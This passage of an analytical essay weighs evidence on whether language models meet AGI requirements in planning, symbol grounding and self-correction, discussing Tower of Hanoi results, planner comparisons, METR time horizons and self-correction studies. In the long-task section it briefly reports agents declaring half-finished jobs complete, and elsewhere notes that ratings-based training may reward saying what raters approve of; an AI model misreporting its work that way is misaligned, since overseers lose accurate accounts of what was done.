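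Lawsen's other complaint, about the length of the answers, is weaker. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the full solution with 12 disks, so the limit cannot explain failures with eight. Lawsen also suggested that models cut long lists short on purpose, and quoted model output to that effect. But with eight disks, the first incorrect move typically came at about move 50, and stopping early does not explain an incorrect move. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models were highly accurate, though Lawsen ran few trials. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models could have succeeded by recalling a well-known program.

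Small errors may explain much of the collapse. If a model gets each move right with a fixed probability $p$, and errors are independent, it completes $n$ disks with probability $p^{\,2^n-1}$:

| Disks | Moves | Success if each move is 99% reliable | Success if each move is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
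| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Each additional disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a small, constant error rate per move looks like a sudden collapse in accuracy. If a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, its first error would come at about move 100 on average, which is close to what Shojaee and colleagues observed. Lawsen objects that such calculations assume a model cannot adapt to its own limitations. The objection is fair, but a model that could adapt should have done better than the figures in the table, and these models did not.

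Later experiments found that models often move in loops, a failure that small slips don't explain. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the Tower of Hanoi. The models chose one move at a time, saw the resulting position, and couldn't make illegal moves. They often looped, and they failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. The experiment used only two models, with one run each. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reported similar loops when two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on the puzzle together. A single copy, asked for a few moves at a time, still struggled at about eight disks. Yet the same model reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had most trouble with four or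 five pairs and a boat for three. The larger boat leaves many ways to succeed, so the size of a puzzle is a poor measure of how much planning it needs.

### Frontier models against planning programs

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a more demanding test and obtained much better results. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from an international planning competition. Some problems had hundreds of blocks and needed more than 1,000 actions. Each model had one attempt and no tools, and a program checked every plan. They compared the models with conventional planning programs, including Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks in 2023.

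| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

This refutes the general claim that language models cannot plan, at least for fully specified problems. GPT-5 also produced one valid plan of 1,729 actions, so the collapse at eight disks was probably not caused by a fixed limit on how long a correct answer can be.

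Random names still lowered the score of every model that had solved any problems with normal names, though Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains despite the random names, for example by identifying one set of rules as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. It may therefore have recalled methods from training. But recognition does not seem to have reduced the loss, because the model solved seven fewer problems in those four domains and seven fewer in the four it didn't recognise.

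It is harder to say how much of this involved finding plans. For the block problems, Gemini often used the known method of putting every block on the table first, so its success there mostly shows that it can recall a method and carry it out over a very long list. It solved all 45 problems in Spanner, where an agent collects tools and tightens nuts, and Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well when the actions are repetitive. In Rovers, which involves coordinating several vehicles on a planet, Gemini solved 16 problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

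The language models also used more computing power than the planning programs. They needed large clusters of specialised chips, while the planning programs had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. This difference affects the cost of producing plans, but it does not matter under a definition of AGI that considers only what a system can do.

### Tasks that take hours

None of these puzzles tests whether a system can keep to a goal during a long task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey, describes how agents fail at such tasks by losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished job complete or drifting away from the goal. It separates the number of decisions a task needs from the size of the model's context window and from the system's memory across sessions. Any of these might cause an agent to fail a long task, so the failure alone doesn't show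 that it planned badly.

The most widely used measure of performance on long tasks is the "50% time horizon" from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

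A 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours is easy to overestimate, because the model fails half its attempts at tasks of that length. If it were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work, it would reach 80 per cent reliability only on tasks of about five hours, and 99 per cent only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Chen and colleagues add that researchers still dispute whether the measure is comparable across generations of models and whether it applies to messier work outside the tests.

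Even a reliable 16-hour result would be ambiguous evidence of planning. A programming task may take a person two days because there is a lot of code to read, not because it needs a long chain of decisions. If the software reports errors, an agent can also succeed by trying something, reading the error and trying again, which requires persistence and the ability to recover from mistakes but very little foresight. A better test of foresight would penalize early mistakes heavily or make them impossible to undo, as in the farm games of Turn Bench, where a player who builds too late has wasted turns.

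These tasks are also far from Hassabis's standard. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long as 16 hours. Reaching that length would take seven doublings, or a little over two years at the rate of one every four months given in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). No current test can confirm that the trend will last that long. A year of labour also differs from a plan that covers a year. Someone saving for a house, for example, may spend only a few hours a month on the plan, but has to keep to it through a change of job and a rise in prices.

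### Borrowing a planner

A language model doesn't have to do all the planning itself. It can translate a request into facts, actions and a goal, and pass them to a conventional planner. In the 2024 tests one such program, Fast Downward, solved all 600 block problems in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer, while o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem and still made mistakes. Alternatively, a model can propose plans and let a separate program check them until one passes. Valmeekam and colleagues report that this approach had already reached 82 per cent on some of the block problems with earlier models, and the checker ensures that the system never outputs an invalid plan. (Whether models can check their own plans is a separate matter.)

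Whether a system should get credit for plans found by Fast Downward, an external planner, depends on the claim being tested. Such plans are not evidence that the network itself can plan, which is why Corrêa and colleagues allowed no tools. If the claim is about the whole system, the plans should count, just as a company gets credit for a delivery schedule that its software produced. But Burnell and colleagues' protocol gives people the same tools as the system, so the human sample would also get Fast Downward. The test would then mostly compare how well people and the system turn a request into a formal problem.

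Translating a problem into a description the planner can use is often the hard part. The planner guarantees a correct plan only for the problem it receives. If the description of a house move omits the width of the front door, the plan can be correct for that description and still fail because the piano doesn't fit through the door. For a company's next ten years, nobody can list the relevant facts and actions in advance, so a better search program would do little to close the gap that Hassabis described.

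## Grounding

Some critics think a language model's words lack grounding, a connection to the things they refer to, because the model has learned from descriptions of the world and never from the world itself. Goertzel included poor symbol grounding in his list of gaps in 2023, and Akinrele and colleagues still listed weak grounding in the environment in 2026.

### The Chinese dictionary

Harnad gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagined learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. This would be very hard for someone learning Chinese as a second language, though people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, drawing on another language and their knowledge of the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, because every definition would lead only to more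 meaningless symbols.

Harnad was criticizing symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. People can interpret such a program's output, but the meaning is in their heads, as it is with the words in a book.

Harnad proposed that words rest on two kinds of mental representation. The first consists of internal copies of what objects project onto the senses, which let us tell two horses apart. The second keeps only the features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and the word "horse" names the category those features define. Other words can then be learned from descriptions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is without seeing one. So even on his account, only some words need a direct connection to the senses.

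Harnad did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and he thought they might be good at learning the features in the second layer. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics*, a 2015 survey, calls his problem ill-posed because it takes over symbolic AI's assumptions about what a symbol is. But *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that language models face an equivalent problem. A model works with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and if those numbers reflect only which words appear near which others, the model has no more access to what the words mean than the reader of the dictionary does.

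### What "grounded" can mean

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses of "grounding" that researchers often confuse. The table adds a sixth, which Akinrele and colleagues have in mind when they discuss agents.

| Sense | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state and the thing it is about | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sights, sounds or movements | "Football" and the action of kicking |
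| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | What a speaker means and what a listener takes it to mean | Two friends making sure they mean the same café |
| Epistemic | A statement and stored information | A chatbot that answers from a company's documents |
| Environmental | An action and its consequences | An agent that runs a program and reads the error |

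Companies that advertise an assistant as "grounded" usually use the word in its epistemic sense, meaning that the assistant bases its answers on source texts. This is useful because an assistant that looks up the refund policy is less likely to invent one. But it only connects text to more text, so it does not meet Harnad's requirement that symbols be connected to the things they refer to.

People can also have one kind of grounding without another. Someone blind from birth has no visual experience of red, yet when she asks for the red coat, she is referring to that coat. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that reference is the central problem, because the other four kinds of grounding on their list connect one representation to another. This applies even to Harnad's solution, since a camera image of a horse is also a representation, and someone still has to explain what makes it about the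 horse. Harnad accepted that an internal copy doesn't mean anything on its own, and he thought its connection to the horse was simply causal.

### The octopus, premise by premise

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known argument against text-only models. In its thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English and has never seen the islands taps the cable. It learns to predict one speaker's replies, and eventually cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. The octopus manages small talk, but when the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only offer vague praise. When she is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has no useful answer.

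The argument behind the story runs:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and what speakers intend to convey, and these intentions concern something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only forms.
3. No system can learn a relation from data that shows only one side of it.
4. Therefore a language model does not learn meaning.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ of an expression $e$ and an intention $i$ it can convey. To understand $e$ is to work out $i$. They apply the same reasoning to a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but never shown what any program does when it runs. They think it would be absurd to expect this model to give a program's output.

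The argument depends heavily on its first premise, which defines meaning. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that this definition by itself rules out understanding in a system that handles only forms. Anyone who defines meaning differently can reject the conclusion without disputing any facts about the models.

The second premise is no longer true of most systems people use. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. They exempt systems that also learn from photographs, from signs of whether a conversation succeeded, or even from some reading-comprehension exercises. Current models usually learn from human ratings of their answers, and many learn from images, so the argument applies much better to GPT-2 than to GPT-5. Bender and Koller also concede that real Java code contains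 unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. They consider these tests partial grounding if the learner can recognise and interpret them.

They cite research on children to support the third premise. Dutch children who watched German television did not learn German from it, and babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from recordings. Joint attention, in which child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it, seems to help. This is good evidence about children, but applied directly to machines it would wrongly imply that language models can't learn fluent German from text alone, which is even less like a conversation than television.

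Bender and Koller also use the story to predict that the octopus will be caught. They tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models did better, and Coelho Mollo and Millière note that these models often give plausible answers to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. Bender and Koller had argued that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies because people keep finding new things to say, but this would be true only if it couldn't generalise.

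They anticipated one such success. They wrote that if models trained separately on text in two languages learned to translate as well as models trained on matched translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. This makes grounding part of the definition of understanding, rather than something a model needs in order to perform well. No performance could then count against the argument, but the argument would also no longer predict any failure by a text-only model.

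### Meaning from other words

One reply is that a word gets its meaning from its role among other words. This account works well for "and" and "but", whose meaning is the part they play in sentences and inferences. It also plausibly explains much of what we know about "bachelor".

Coelho Mollo and Millière think relations between words aren't enough to ground words such as "north", because more than one set of things can fit the same pattern of relations. Suppose $f$ assigns each direction word to a direction in the world and preserves all the relations, so that north is opposite south and east is a quarter-turn clockwise from north. Let $g$ turn every direction halfway round. Then $g \circ f$, which assigns "north" to south and "east" to west, also preserves all these relations, so we cannot tell from the relations alone which assignment is correct.

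Real text contains many more clues. For example, the statement that the sun rises in the east rules out the half-turn, provided that "sun" and "rises" already have the right meanings. A large enough body of text may leave only one sensible way to match the words to the world. Philosophers object that other matches always exist if we allow strange enough relations, so something has to make one of them the right one. I think this objection is correct about what reference is, but it has little bearing on what a model can do. A model that needs only one or two hints to match its words to the world is in a much better position than the reader of the Chinese dictionary.

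### Reference through causes and training

Coelho Mollo and Millière offer a different reply, based on philosophical theories of how brain states come to be about things. Most of these theories rely on a causal connection that carries information, as smoke carries information about fire, and a history that gives the state a function, which it can then fail to perform. For example, neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them for it, and they misrepresent the scene if they fire when no edge is present.

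Language models have one ingredient of grounding, a causal connection to the world, but only indirectly, since the world affects people and people write the text. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because their words connect, through other people's, to somebody who has.

The second ingredient is harder to find, because predicting the next word is a task about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière find it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. If the raters reward truthful answers, the model acquires the function of saying true things about the world, and it fails to perform that function when it gives a false answer.

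This is the weakest step in Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument. Raters reward what they believe, so a model trained on their rankings will learn to repeat a mistake that most of them make. Its function could just as well be to say what raters approve of as to say what is true. In response to a related worry, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a representation can be wrong most of the time and still have its function, as when a nervous animal keeps reacting to predators that aren't there. But the doubt here is about which function the training created. Training in which a program has to run correctly avoids this doubt, because the result doesn't depend on what anyone believes, but it connects the model only to software.

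Coelho Mollo and Millière use another thought experiment to challenge the idea that sensory data would settle whether a model's words refer to things in the world. In it, implants record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network is trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick. But like a language model, it would have learned only from data produced by people's encounters with the world. They conclude that training on images or having a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They still expect such a network to know far more about the world than a language model does, but consider this a difference of degree.

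They argue that a model's internal states can be about things, but explicitly do not claim that the model understands those things. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, a more cautious paper from June 2026, says that if reference arises in language models at all, it does so because people's use of words to refer has left patterns in language, which training turns into stable numerical relations.

### What text-trained models have picked up

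Several experiments that Coelho Mollo and Millière review measured how much of the world's structure a model can recover from text. Liétard and colleagues (2021) tried to read the coordinates of cities, and whether two countries share a border, from the internal states of language models. All the models did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave models small worlds drawn with text characters, in which the position of one special character illustrated a direction. After a few examples, GPT-3 could name directions it hadn't been shown, even when the researchers rotated the world so that the usual link between "north" and the top of the page no longer helped. It also did well at giving the numerical codes that computers use for colours, but this is weaker evidence of grounding because web pages often list colour names next to their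 codes.

Li and colleagues (2023) compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images. A simple linear mapping could match the internal representations of one kind to those of the other, and the match improved as the models grew. In a similar experiment, Merullo and colleagues (2023) found that a linear mapping from an image model into a language model was often enough to produce accurate captions. Bender and Koller had imagined almost this situation, with a model trained on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs. They considered it plainly unfair to ask such a model how many dogs in a picture were jumping. They were right that something is missing, since researchers need matched examples to find the mapping, but the missing part turns out to be fairly small.

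*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, a February 2026 paper, extends the claim to sound and recordings of brain activity. It argues that all these sources converge on a common arrangement of meanings, so text alone can contain "implicit grounding". The convergence is evidence that text preserves much of the structure available through the senses, but it does not explain how words refer to particular things, because two maps can match perfectly without anything to indicate which city they depict.

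### Where text falls short

Psychologists can look for what text leaves out by asking people to rate, usually from 0 to 5, how strongly a word is connected to each sense or to movements of parts of the body. They then give a model almost the same instructions and compare the ratings. Xu and colleagues published such a comparison in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, a study of ambiguous English words, models have reproduced many other kinds of human word ratings, but Xu and colleagues' results suggest that they struggle with sensory and motor ones. One would expect this pattern if the models lacked something that only a body provides.

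Another possible explanation is that the words appeared in isolation, and many words have several meanings. A person who sees "bat" may think of swinging one, while the model averages in the animal as well. Wu and colleagues found that further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's ratings. Since those ratings are only text and numbers, the model may already have had much of the information and needed only to learn how people use the scale. Or it may have learned to imitate the ratings without understanding any better what a kick is like. To tell which, researchers would have to test the retrained model on something other than ratings, such as predicting which of two unfamiliar movements is more awkward.

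*Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025), a commentary on Xu and colleagues' study, notes that people also acquire concepts from language alone, and treats models as a way to separate what language and the senses each contribute. On this view, a difference between human and model ratings shows where experience adds something to language, but it doesn't show that the model's words are meaningless. A person who has never been able to smell would probably give unusual ratings for "vinegar" but could still understand a request to buy some.

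*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes a stricter comparison, between a text-only model and a grounded model of the same concepts. If nobody can measure a difference, there is little reason to say that grounding matters for the question at hand. This standard is sensible for AGI too, as long as the tests include tasks where experience ought to help, such as judging whether a pile of plates is about to fall.

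### LeCun's world models

LeCun's case against language models is about prediction and doesn't depend on a theory of meaning. To act sensibly, a system has to predict the effects of its actions. A person reaching for a full cup knows roughly how it will tip, though hardly anyone has written this down in useful detail. LeCun therefore wants machines to learn world models mainly from sensory data such as video. These models would predict at several levels of abstraction, much as a person who knocks over a cup can foresee a wet table without foreseeing every drop.

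Akinrele and colleagues similarly complain that many systems rely on statistical associations instead of explicit models of their surroundings. They say this makes it harder for these systems to anticipate consequences and cope with unfamiliar situations.

Recent results are good evidence against the broad version of this claim, that a language model cannot predict the consequences of actions. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, language models produced valid plans of more than 1,000 actions, which would be hard to do without tracking, in some form, what each action changes.

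But those tests stated every rule of the world in advance. LeCun's argument is about the physical world, where nobody can state every rule that governs even a cup of coffee. Refuting it would take a different result, such as a system trained mainly on text that could handle unfamiliar objects as well as a person. Many current models also learn from images, so the dispute is now more about how much sensory data is needed and whether processing it requires a new design than about whether such data helps.

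Watching may not be enough to learn cause and effect either. Someone who only sees umbrellas and wet streets together can't tell whether one causes the other or rain causes both. Opening an umbrella on a dry day would show that umbrellas don't make streets wet. A model trained on recorded video is limited to observation, but an agent that edits and runs a program can test causes, at least within software. This may partly explain why agents have advanced faster at programming than at housework.

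### Is grounding a separate requirement?

Neither of the two main lists of abilities has an entry for grounding. Burnell and colleagues list control of a body and perception, including combining information from different senses. They classify intuitive physics as general knowledge, under memory, so a test designer could examine it with written questions alone. A system might then pass by knowing that a full cup spills when it tips, without being able to carry one. They leave touch, smell and temperature out of the detailed taxonomy, though they say that these senses could be very useful to a system that helps with cooking or manufacturing, and that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

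On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, a text-only system would lose all 20 points for sight and hearing and another six for working memory, so it could score at most 74 per cent. It could not meet their definition of AGI because it can't see or hear, and whether its words refer to anything would not affect its score.

Conversely, the network trained on people's recorded lives might pass every test of sight and hearing, and a philosopher could still doubt that its states were about the world. If the philosopher is right but the lack of grounding doesn't affect anything the system does, grounding can be a requirement for general intelligence only by definition. If it does affect what the system does, a broad enough set of tests should reveal it, as with the shortcomings of Otto's notebook.

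I would therefore not add reference to a list of requirements, but I would add tasks that involve handling real objects. Gubrud's job-based definition requires such tasks, whereas a system could get full marks under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition without ever handling an object.

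## Self-correction

A system that repairs its own mistakes can make many of them and still finish a long task. A model that gets 99 per cent of its Tower of Hanoi moves right would solve the eight-disk puzzle 8 per cent of the time. If it also repaired nine in ten of its errors and caused no new ones, it would succeed 77 per cent of the time. Akinrele and colleagues count self-correction among the gaps and call it "limited and fragile" in current systems.

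### Noticing, locating and repairing

Correcting an error requires noticing that something is wrong, finding the mistake, and fixing it. A bookkeeper whose totals don't match has noticed an error, but may take an hour to find the wrong entry and then need the receipt to fix it.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured separately how often models detect their errors and how often they repair them. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5 per cent of its errors but repaired only 26.8 per cent, while a Claude model detected 10.1 per cent and repaired 29.1 per cent. A model can repair more errors than it detects because a second attempt may be correct even if the model did not detect the error in the first. The models performed worse when given their own guesses about where the error was, and Claude's repair rate fell to 12.8 per cent.

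The strongest of the three models, from DeepSeek, was right 94 per cent of the time but repaired only 16.7 per cent of its errors. The paper's explanation, according to Chen and colleagues, is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. If so, the problem could grow as models improve. But DeepSeek made only 30 errors and repaired five, so its true repair rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 34 per cent. That range includes the other two models' rates.

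The source of the feedback also matters. In intrinsic self-correction, the model reviews its answer without outside information. In external correction, it receives a signal such as a failed software test, a search result or a comment from a person. A failed test reveals that there is an error and often helps locate it, so a model that then fixes the program has shown only that it can repair errors.

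Self-correction is different from calibrated confidence, which means being right about as often as one's stated confidence implies. A model that is "60 per cent sure" of every answer and gets 60 per cent right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to change. Burnell and colleagues list confidence calibration, error monitoring and error correction as separate abilities within metacognition, along with knowing one's own limits, judging where information came from and choosing a good way to study.

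### The arithmetic of a second look

A review can turn right answers into wrong ones. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and $b$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy afterwards is

$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)f$$

so the review helps only if

$$\frac{f}{b} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, then corrects 30 per cent of its wrong answers and spoils 10 per cent of its right ones. It corrects six answers and spoils eight, so accuracy falls from 80 to 78 per cent. This happens even though the model is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, because it starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

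Reitich (2026) shows in *Correction and Corruption* that for self-correction to raise accuracy, the ratio of $f$ to $b$ must exceed 3 when accuracy is 75 per cent and 19 when it is 95 per cent. A model at 95 per cent that spoils more than one right answer in 19 will lose accuracy even if it repairs every error. The same values of $f$ and $b$ can therefore raise accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones.

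Repeated review does not solve the problem, because accuracy moves towards $f/(f+b)$ if the two rates stay constant. In the example, this limit is 75 per cent. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which a perfect checker ended the review as soon as an answer was right. This reduced $b$ to zero, so accuracy could rise above the limit for unaided review.

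For a system that rewrites only the claims it flags, *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) breaks the two rates down further:

$$f = r_d\, r_p \qquad b = \phi\, \rho$$

Here $r_d$ is the share of wrong claims that the system flags, and $r_p$ is the share of those flagged claims that it corrects. $\phi$ is the share of correct claims that it flags by mistake, and $\rho$ is the share of those that it then makes wrong. If a model never learned some fact about a rare compound, $r_p$ is close to zero, so it has to look the fact up, because flagging more errors won't raise its accuracy.

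### Unaided review in 2023

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's score fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one review and 89.0 after two. GPT-3.5's score barely changed on those problems, but on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent after one review. All four models tested on both sets of questions scored lower on each after two reviews than before. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

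The GPT-4 figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. Reitich points out that GPT-4 first got 191 of the 200 problems right, which left only nine errors to fix, and got 183 right after the review. It may have fixed all nine errors and changed 17 right answers to wrong ones, or fixed none and changed eight. The published totals fit both cases, so they show that the review did harm overall, but not that GPT-4 was unable to fix its mistakes.

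Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting large gains from self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop reviewing its work. With this method, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent. Nearly all of that gain could have come from learning that the first answer was wrong. Each question has five options, so two random guesses among the other four would correct half the errors and raise the score to about 88 per cent.

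Other gains came from unfair comparisons. When copies of a model debated problems, they scored 83.0 per cent using nine responses, but a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2. In a writing task, the review prompt contained instructions missing from the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues added them to the first prompt, the model's score fell from 81.8 per cent before the review to 75.1 after it.

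*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed this literature and found no successful self-correction on general tasks when the only feedback came from prompting a model. It also found that correction worked well with reliable outside feedback, that a few tasks were unusually suited to it, and that large-scale fine-tuning could teach it. Reasoning models soon made the fine-tuning finding much more important.

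### What reinforcement learning changed

People who write the answers for ordinary fine-tuning usually remove their mistakes first. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "hold on", in several training sets. The median example in the ordinary sets contained none. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the median examples contained 30 and 170.

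Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a model's own attempts when the final answer is right. An attempt that goes wrong, backtracks and ends correctly can earn the same reward as a flawless one. The model therefore learns to backtrack, which it could hardly learn by imitating polished answers.

Tsui tested the effect by planting the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. The "self-correction blind spot" is

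$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

where each $A$ is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer. A model that does so for 80 per cent of the user's mistakes and 20 per cent of its own has a blind spot of 75 per cent.

The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models without reasoning training, and was 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. In reasoning models it was small or negative. For example, Llama 3.3 70B had a blind spot of 69 per cent on school mathematics, but a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning was slightly better at correcting its own mistakes than the user's. That version had only imitated R1's reasoning, so once reinforcement learning has produced examples of backtracking, other models can learn to backtrack through ordinary fine-tuning.

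Much of the ability seems to exist before this training. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the planted mistake, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3 per cent. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 56.7 to 90.2 per cent, close to the 90.8 per cent of its reasoning counterpart, R1. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, also found that models without training in long reasoning often fixed errors planted in their reasoning. They suggest that the newer training amplifies a trait the models already had.

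However, every case in Tsui's test contains a mistake, so the test cannot show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. The two conditions also differ in more than the source of the mistake. When the mistake is in the user's message, the model gets a new turn to reply, but a mistake in its own answer may come just where it would normally stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these explanations. The effect was also much smaller for mistakes the models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these were presented as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent.

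### Unaided review in 2026

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the unaided review with five newer models. The SAT task is to assign true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE is a set of expert-level questions. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the shares of answers that the paper reports as repaired and spoiled.

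| Task | Model | Before | After | Wrong answers repaired ($f$) | Right answers spoiled ($b$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 73% | 0% |
| SAT | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3.5% |
| HLE, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
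| HLE, multiple choice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

For the five models combined, the review raised scores on every benchmark, so the blanket claim that models cannot correct themselves without help is out of date. The gains were largest where a model could check its answer against explicit rules. The rules for plans are just as explicit, yet GPT-4 had often misjudged ready-made plans, so the newer models may be better at checking.

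The rise in Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on HLE is weak evidence of self-correction. After its review, the model was right on 12 per cent of the questions it had first got wrong and only 23 per cent of those it had first got right, which looks more like answering the questions afresh than finding mistakes. The score rose because the model had few right answers to lose, and the rise was not statistically significant.

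Stav and colleagues also did not compare the review with a majority vote, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation. More revision does not always improve results. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99 per cent of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that its training methods produced fewer corrections but higher accuracy than some rival methods, because the models revised more selectively.

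### Feedback from outside

An error message gives a programming agent information it could not get by rereading its code, but the feedback has to be reliable. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that many reported successes on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, reflect weak tests or leaked training data. A program that passes a weak test may still be wrong, and the agent then gets no sign of the error.

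Advice from a weaker model can make a language model less accurate. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 worked solutions from a weaker Mistral model for 500 arithmetic problems. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 per cent. When Mistral received Llama's solutions instead, its accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 per cent.

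If the claim is about the whole system, a system should get credit for finding errors by running its own tests, just as it should for using a borrowed planner. The results without such tests matter more for work where none exist, such as advising a client whether to settle a lawsuit, because a mistake may not be discovered until it is too late to fix.

### Metacognition as a requirement

Burnell and colleagues include metacognition among their ten faculties, but Hendrycks and colleagues' CHC-based list does not. Apart from the points for avoiding hallucination, the Hendrycks scale gives little direct credit for detecting one's own errors. A system that made few mistakes on the tests could therefore get full marks even if it rarely detected its own mistakes.

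Self-correction makes more sense as a practical requirement for long tasks than as part of the definition of AGI. Nobody would call a system less intelligent for lacking self-correction if it never made mistakes. But real systems do make mistakes, so they need a way to catch them during long tasks.

Huang, Tsui and Stav and their colleagues tested only models, so it is unclear whether people meet the standard. Tsui compares the blind spot to people's tendency to overlook their own biases, but calls the resemblance superficial. People do miss errors in their own work, which is why publishers employ proofreaders and companies hire auditors. A model reviewing its work unaided lacks the help that people rely on for important work.

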